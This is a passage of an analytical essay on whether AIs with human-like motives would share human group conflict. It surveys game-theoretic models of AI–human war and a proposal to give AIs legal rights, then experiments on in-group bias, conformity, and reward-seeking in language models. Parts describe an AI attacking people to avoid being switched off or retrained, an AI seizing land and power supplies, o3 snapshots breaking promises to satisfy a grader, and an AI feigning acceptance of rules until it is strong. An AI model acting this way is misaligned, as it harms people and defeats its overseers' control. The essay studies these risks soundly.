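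One is poor information. Each side has to estimate who would win a kind of war that nobody has ever fought. A general can't tell from an AI's score on a multiple-choice test how it would fight. AIs might also reason about evidence differently from people, so both sides could study the same facts and each expect to win. People may be especially overconfident if they think of AIs as tools that could never resist.

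AI also keeps improving. If people expect AIs to be much stronger in a few years, they have a reason to attack now, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to strike first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because they leave no time to adjust a deal gradually. Some deals would themselves change who is stronger. An AI that agreed to an off switch would weaken its position against people, much as the Finns would have weakened theirs against Stalin by giving him the islands he wanted.

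The third reason is a lack of focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for obvious stopping places that people can settle on without discussion. Rivers, coastlines and the line between nuclear and ordinary bombs can all help two enemies keep a war limited in this way. Suppose each side gets 40 from a limited war and 10 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 30. If *q* is the probability that the enemy will hold back, then holding back is worth 40*q*, and total war is worth 30*q* + 10(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only if *q* is above one half, so each side has to think the other is more likely than not to hold back.

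Human armies often have that confidence because they have similar things to lose. Each side may spare the other's cities because it wants its own to be spared. AIs might have no cities and no civilians, and germs wouldn't hurt them. Their data centres might also be inside human cities, so people couldn't bomb them without killing other people.

Goldstein therefore suggests measuring AIs' abilities better, limiting how fast they improve, and making them more like humans. They could analyse evidence in ways closer to ours, and some could be civilians while others were soldiers. They might have physical bodies, or a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests giving them a place in democratic institutions.

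This kind of likeness differs from the sympathy that Hinton or Byrnes would build in. It would give AIs things that people could threaten, and make each side easier for the other to predict. That might well help keep a war limited, but it could also create new reasons to fight. Francis and Charles understood each other very well, but they fought because both wanted Milan. If AIs cared about territory as people do, they might not be content with Antarctica. Goldstein also says his analysis doesn't apply to AIs that are vastly stronger than people, just as it doesn't apply to a person who steps on an anthill.

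### Giving AI legal rights

Peter Salib, a law professor, worked with Goldstein on a way for people and AIs to benefit more from peace. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), starts from the fact that the law now treats an AI as its owner's property. A company will usually want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI, if capable, will want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein count both switching off an AI and an AI's attempt to overpower people as attacks. The table gives payoffs they invented, and only the relative sizes matter.

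| What the two sides do | Without contract rights | With contract rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only the AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| Only people attack | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, through trade |

Without contract rights, the AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. If people attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though both would have preferred peace. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to be switched off.

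Salib and Goldstein also reject giving AIs only a right not to be deleted. Such a right could work with the payoffs in the table. People could make the AI work for them, keep 3,500 and leave it 1,500, which is more than it would get by fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal would hold. The AI would still need more than 1,000, which would leave people with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but an AI left alone would do better to attack.

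Their own proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who harms them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. It would need property rights so that its owner couldn't take whatever it earned, and the right to sue so that people couldn't force it to work by threatening to destroy it. Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to start a war, because the winner could abolish them.

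If each trade gives both sides 3, each will have earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, which makes peace worth more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging because Israel is far stronger, though the Israelis in the experiment did not have to give up any land.

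Trade doesn't make peace certain, because each side still does best to attack if it expects an attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, a side does better to trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to trade. If it is worth 10,000, the figure falls to about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people can still easily control AIs, to show at some sacrifice that people mean to cooperate.

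The calculation also depends on the AI valuing future trades almost as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein leave this out, and say that allowing for it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the value of each trade falls too quickly, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and never reaches 5,000. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the loss is below 0.06 per cent per trade. That is quite possible with billions of quick trades, but much less likely if the AI expects to stop needing people soon.

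Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, which could do people great harm but would risk a lot by trying. People can control much weaker AIs anyway. A much stronger AI could win while losing almost nothing, and Salib and Goldstein accept that granting or withholding rights would then make no difference. Because an AI might use its earnings to become that strong, they would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private, and would punish violations severely. But those laws would have to work while the AI was still weak enough to punish. Law did not stop the much stronger United States from taking the Cherokee's land, even though the Cherokee had treaties, property and a Supreme Court ruling.

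### Would people still have anything to sell?

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on people remaining useful trading partners even if AIs become better at every job. It relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a task if your time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300.

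The principle is correct, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing either for research or for controlling robots that repair computers, and a person can also do either job.

| | Research in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Research given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 units | 100 | 10 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 1 | 1 unit |

The AI is 1,000 times better than a person at research and 100 times better at repairs. It still gains by paying a person less than 10 units for a repair, and the person gains from any payment above 1 unit. But the person can earn at most 80 units in an eight-hour day.

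Now suppose that the land and energy needed to feed one person for a day could instead help the AI produce 500 units of research. Food will then cost about 500 units a day, because farmers could otherwise sell the land and energy to the AI. A worker who earns 80 can't afford it and starves, even though both sides gain from every repair.

People who owned the land could live well by renting it out, but the AI could end that income by taking the land. It could gain at most 72 units a day from a person's repairs, if it paid 1 unit for each of eight repairs that would otherwise cost it 10. By seizing the land that feeds that person, it would gain 500 units and lose at most those 72. Only the losses from a fight, or the AI's own reluctance, would make it keep trading.

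The result changes if the AI is short of computer chips but has plenty of energy, because people don't need chips to survive. If the same land and energy could produce only 20 units of research, food would be cheap. A person paid 3 units a repair would earn 24 a day, enough to buy food, while the AI would gain 56 from the repairs, more than it would get from the land. Salib and Goldstein think that a more capable AI might overcome an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But they accept that an AI that stayed short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

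Something similar happened to working horses. Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924, as engines took over their work. The economist Gregory Clark, who gives these figures in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), points out that there was always some wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

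## Would an AI with human-like motives inherit human group conflict?

If people stopped being useful, as horses did, their safety would depend on whether the AI cared about them. An AI with human-like motives might care about them, but it would differ from a person in how it came to exist, how it multiplies and whom it meets. Some of these differences make group conflict more likely.

Byrnes proposes leaving out hostile drives, which is the change that most clearly helps. An AI that took no pleasure in an enemy's suffering would have no reason to humiliate prisoners. But loyalty and the wish for approval helped keep the men of Battalion 101 shooting, and an AI without spite could still have both motives.

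AIs also don't compete to leave offspring. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, parochial altruists spread because their children settled the losers' land, and nothing like that has shaped language models. Companies decide which models to copy, mostly by what customers will pay for. This removes one source of hostility, but only while people do the choosing. If AIs ever managed their own copying, they could evolve the drives that LeCun and Zador say they lack. Suppose one AI in a million had a quirk that got it 10 per cent more copies than the others in every round of copying. After 145 rounds, AIs with the quirk would outnumber the rest, and a round might take a day instead of a human generation.

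Copying could also produce an unusually united group. Copies that each wanted computing time for themselves would compete for it, as Francis and Charles competed for what they both wanted. But copies that all wanted the same outcome would have little to quarrel about. Human groups are rarely that united. Some of Trapp's men asked to stop shooting, and some Hutus helped Tutsis escape. If one copy of an AI were willing to attack people, the others probably would be too, so none of them would hide the victims or report the plan. The same uniformity would help inspectors, because whatever they learn from testing one copy should apply to the rest.

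### Who would be inside the circle?

An AI's human-like sympathy would protect only those it extended to. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways in which a human-like AI could end up with the wrong moral circle. It might exclude some people and be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. Or it might draw the circle too widely, for example by including teddy bears and spending resources on their welfare that could have gone to people.

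Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, ways of walking, the sound of speech and soft touch. The detectors reliably respond to our relatives but not to bacteria. People differ on the cases in between, and some care about the feelings of flies. A person's view can also change. Someone who has always seen bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. Byrnes adds that people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that they lean towards whichever feels better.

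An AI would have no such detectors unless programmers supplied them, and one that dealt with people mainly through text would rarely see a face or hear a voice. It would have to learn whom to care about, and it could easily learn an answer that no human culture has taught.

Other AIs are the hardest case. Suppose an AI gave every running copy of a model the same weight as a person, and there were 800 billion copies. The world's 8 billion people would then be 1 per cent of those it cared about, and it might sacrifice us out of sympathy for the rest. It isn't obvious that this would be a mistake, because nobody knows whether AIs have any welfare. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a similar AI that gives almost equal weight to all living things and so builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most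 numerous animals on Earth.

### Do today's models side with other AIs?

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's experiments for 64 AI agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Each agent played a school pupil and divided points between two others by choosing from a list of 13 columns. Column 7 gave the two about the same number of points, and column 1 gave the most to the agent's own group. In one list, column 1 gave 19 points to the agent's groupmate and took 14 from the outsider.

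In the first version, the researchers split the agents at random into two groups. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human. The table gives the average column that agents chose when dividing points between a groupmate and an outsider.

| What the outsider loses for each point the groupmate gains | Outsiders are AIs | Outsiders are humans |
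|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favoured their own group against other AIs, even when this lowered the total, but they treated humans evenly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned human favouritism from its training text, along with a separate norm of fairness towards people. When the researchers undermined the agents' belief that they were dealing with people, the bias came back.

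*Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose repeatedly between outcomes, then calculated how much of one thing a model would give up for another. GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. But it also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, where it was developed. These rankings are disturbing, but they don't look much like group loyalty.

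Some apparent loyalty between AIs may be a shared taste in style. Laurito and colleagues found that language models prefer text written by language models, which they called AI–AI bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed their results and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. A loyal model would be expected to prefer its own text most, so a shared taste is the more likely explanation, though some attachment to AIs in general remains possible. Such a taste could still hurt people, for example if a model that sorted job applications gave lower scores to people who wrote their own. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, report another bias that is easy to mistake for loyalty. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the salary that models predicted by about 10 per cent. This bias favours the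 field of AI and benefits the people who work in it.

The best evidence that models care about each other, or at least act as if they did, comes from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). It tested five recent models in seven settings where AIs work with other AIs. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration, followed by Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Opus was the most likely to support a junior agent that expressed distress, and to build protections into experiments it designed on other models, such as a way for them to leave a conversation.

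If AIs have welfare, this is what a decent colleague would do. But consideration for other AIs could also lead a model to help a misaligned one. The study cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as a sign that such cooperation happens, although it is unclear whether concern for welfare caused it. None of these tests shows models treating humans as enemies. The more realistic worry, as with the Dortmund and Schalke fans, is that generosity towards one's own side can be enough to hurt outsiders.

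### Do models have peers?

In an online exchange about human-like AI, two people disagreed about why genocide happens. One argued that the genocide of Native Americans and the slave trade to North America came from false beliefs, not psychopathy. The other thought that false beliefs, psychopathy and ordinary self-interest had all played a part, and that the false beliefs were rarely honest mistakes. In this second view, many people talk themselves into believing that the victims started it or aren't really human, because this lets them avoid a dangerous quarrel with their peers and still feel like good people. Others know better but go along because their families would suffer if they refused.

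The first person accepted that peer pressure was important, and found this reassuring because a language model has no peers. It either works out its own conclusions or repeats what the public or experts believe. It has also learned how strongly our culture condemns genocide. It would therefore be hard to convert to a morality that allowed it to destroy humanity, though it might still pretend to accept goals it rejected.

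The evidence from Browning's policemen and Straus's prisoners supports the second person's account of genocide. If that account is right, knowing the facts offers little protection, because people can avoid conclusions that would put them at odds with their friends. The training text could also push a model either way, because it contains the propaganda as well as the condemnation. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) found that a model from Meta's Llama family predicted stronger feelings for a sufferer when the observer shared the sufferer's race, nationality or religion. A model can predict a gap in empathy without having one, but a system that learns to act like human characters may pick up the gap too. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models usually exaggerate the biases in their training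 text and can form new biases about groups that never appeared there.

Many models now work in teams and can see what the other models do. The claim that models have no peers was fair only when a chatbot talked to one person at a time. Something like peer pressure can affect models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) showed 12 models a unanimous wrong answer from several other models and told them which group everyone belonged to. The models trusted their own group more, and how far they conformed depended on whether the others belonged to it.

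Peers can also affect how generously models treat each other. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, built about 4,400 small societies of agents from 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and recorded what it gave and received. Chen then tested each agent with single decisions that differed in only one respect.

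In earlier studies, agents gave away points they could not keep for themselves. Under those conditions, the group label alone was typically worth about 6 points out of 10 to the agent's own side. When agents could keep the points, the label was worth only about 2. What they had seen in the ten rounds mattered more in that case, adding between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

To find out why, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented histories. The table shows how many more points agents then gave to their own group than to the other group.

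| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | The agent's group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most of the agents were conformists and had no fixed loyalty to their own side. In the real rounds, Astra, Sonnet and Opus almost always split the points equally from the start, so there was no favouritism to copy. But when the invented history contained favouritism, Astra copied it. Opus 5.5 was an encouraging exception, because it copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

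Conformity also affected punishment. On most models, nearly all agents would give up a point to publicly disown a member of their group who had cheated. If the rest of the group excused the cheating, that share fell to 44 per cent on GPT-4.1, 42 per cent on GPT-4o and 8 per cent on o3. Such agents would not police their own group well if it had come to tolerate the offence.

So the hope that an AI would be immune to peer pressure looks wrong, at least for most of these models. Their conformity would still make them safer if the other AIs around them treated people well, and the early behaviour of a group of AIs could matter a great deal. AIs also would not necessarily unite against us. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents cooperated less well when they knew their partners' model family. Rival families of AIs might seek human allies against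 each other, much as Cortés and the Tlaxcalans allied against the Aztecs.

### What the tests can say about motives

A model that gives more points to the Blue group might be loyal to Blue, but it might also be playing the part that the instructions suggest, or recognising Tajfel's experiment and reproducing its well-known result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran a minimal-group test on gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, and mainly found that the model often refused to take part. It refused in up to 23.8 per cent of trials when it had no assigned personality, but in fewer than 5 per cent when it was assigned an agreeable or disagreeable one. When it did answer, it showed stronger favouritism in the standard version of the test than in an altered one, as one would expect if it was partly repeating what it had read.

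Small changes in wording can matter as much. When Chen deleted one sentence telling the agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share who gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. That drop would be surprising if the agents were deeply attached to that side.

Such experiments are better at showing what changes a model's behaviour than at showing its motives. Chen's result on conformity is fairly convincing because the agents' choices closely followed the invented histories in both directions. But points are worth nothing to a language model, so an agent's sharing them fairly with people doesn't show that it would share electricity, or that it would stay fair if people were about to switch it off.

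### Training for the grader

Even if a model starts with human-like motives, further training may replace them. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often scores the model's work. A model that seeks a high score and a model that pursues its developers' goals will usually act the same way, so they are hard to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what models believe about the grader.

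Researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty; for the other, they said the opposite. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a programming task.

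| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The late snapshot's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over training, the model sided more and more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leaders and left out the grader. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and weaker or uncertain on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

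These were unfinished versions of one model, and companies normally add safety training before release. The method also can't show whether a model values a high score for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. But the results suggest that reinforcement learning can displace a human motive, such as keeping one's word. Marks and colleagues had expected that much heavier training of this kind might weaken a chatbot's human character.

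Caring about a grader only superficially resembles the wish for approval that Byrnes wants an AI to have. A person who wants to be admired for honesty has some reason to be honest when alone. A grader is a program and can't admire anyone, and a model that cares only about its score has nothing to guide it once the scoring stops. Such a model would lack several of the motives behind human massacres, since it would have no tribe, no honour to defend and nobody to avenge, but it would also have no reason of its own to spare us.

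### If shared motives fail, are alien ones worse?

The fact that human groups with the same motives have exterminated each other doesn't show that an AI with alien motives would be more dangerous still. That inference assumes that danger always grows with difference. Human history can't confirm this, since both sides in every war were human, and there is some reason to doubt it. People with the same motives may compete for the same things, as when two stamp collectors fall out over a rare stamp that a birdwatcher wouldn't want. Status-seeking, revenge and love of a homeland all cause wars, and an alien mind might have none of these motives.

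The argument is stronger when it is based on the resources an AI would need. An AI with no interest in status or revenge could still want people's land and energy as a means to its own ends, and it might have no sympathy to hold it back. The danger therefore depends on whether the AI has a reason to take what people need and whether anything in its motives stops it. To use invented figures, suppose a human-like AI has a 90 per cent chance of having such a reason, and its conscience stops it four times in five. The chance that it takes what people need is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. For an alien AI with a 60 per cent chance of having a reason and nothing to stop it, the chance is 60 per cent, more than three times as high. But if the same alien AI refused to seize power 95 times in 100, the chance would be 3 per cent.

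Yudkowsky and Soares would regard the last case as very hard to achieve, and they don't think partial likeness to humans helps much. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might give us the same "best" day forever. One with something like human curiosity and the human wish to conserve nature might preserve people, but only after editing them to suit its taste, much as kind people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. They don't think an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice. Unless it cares about people in exactly the right way, they argue, a future it controls will contain nothing we would want.

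Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that remakes the world to suit its long-term goals, but thinks developers should build a different kind. An AI with exactly the right long-term goals would still have a reason to take over, because it could do more good in charge. So even an AI that shares human ends would need a firm refusal to do certain things, whatever the results, to keep it from seizing power. Someone with a rule against lying, for example, may refuse to tell one lie today even if that means telling five tomorrow. Nunuku's law was a rule of this kind, and Moriori kept it when breaking it might have saved them.

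Carlsmith argues that an AI with a somewhat strange mind can still refuse forbidden actions. One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different idea that matches honesty throughout training and differs from it only in odd cases. The second AI may still be honest whenever it matters. Two people who value honesty would also disagree about some far-fetched examples, and we don't conclude that one of them is a liar. Carlsmith thinks rejecting forbidden actions is more like recognising a cat in a photograph, whereas ruling the universe well is more like producing the most cat-like picture possible, which takes a more exact idea of a cat.

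Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, even if no human has those motives. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would count if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. He is fairly hopeful that AIs can be given human-like motives. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. But language models learn what people mean by honesty early in training, so developers can try to train them to value it, though a model can understand honesty without caring about it.

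A rule against seizing power can fail in ways familiar from human history. An AI with a strong goal will look for actions that the rule doesn't quite forbid. Spanish commanders found one when they read the *Requerimiento* to sleeping villages, and the Spanish Crown found another when it banned enslaving Indians and then made them work in its mines. If the rule has too little weight, the AI will break it when the prize is large enough, and if it has too much, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. An AI might also only pretend to accept the rule until it was strong enough to ignore it, and Carlsmith says he is very worried about this.

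Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, does not present any of this as reassuring. Strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and he calls relying on them "an extremely scary situation". He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, because people can still limit their opportunities to seize power and check much of their work. He wants to use those AIs to find a better way of building superintelligence, so that nobody has to trust one with a mix of alien motives.
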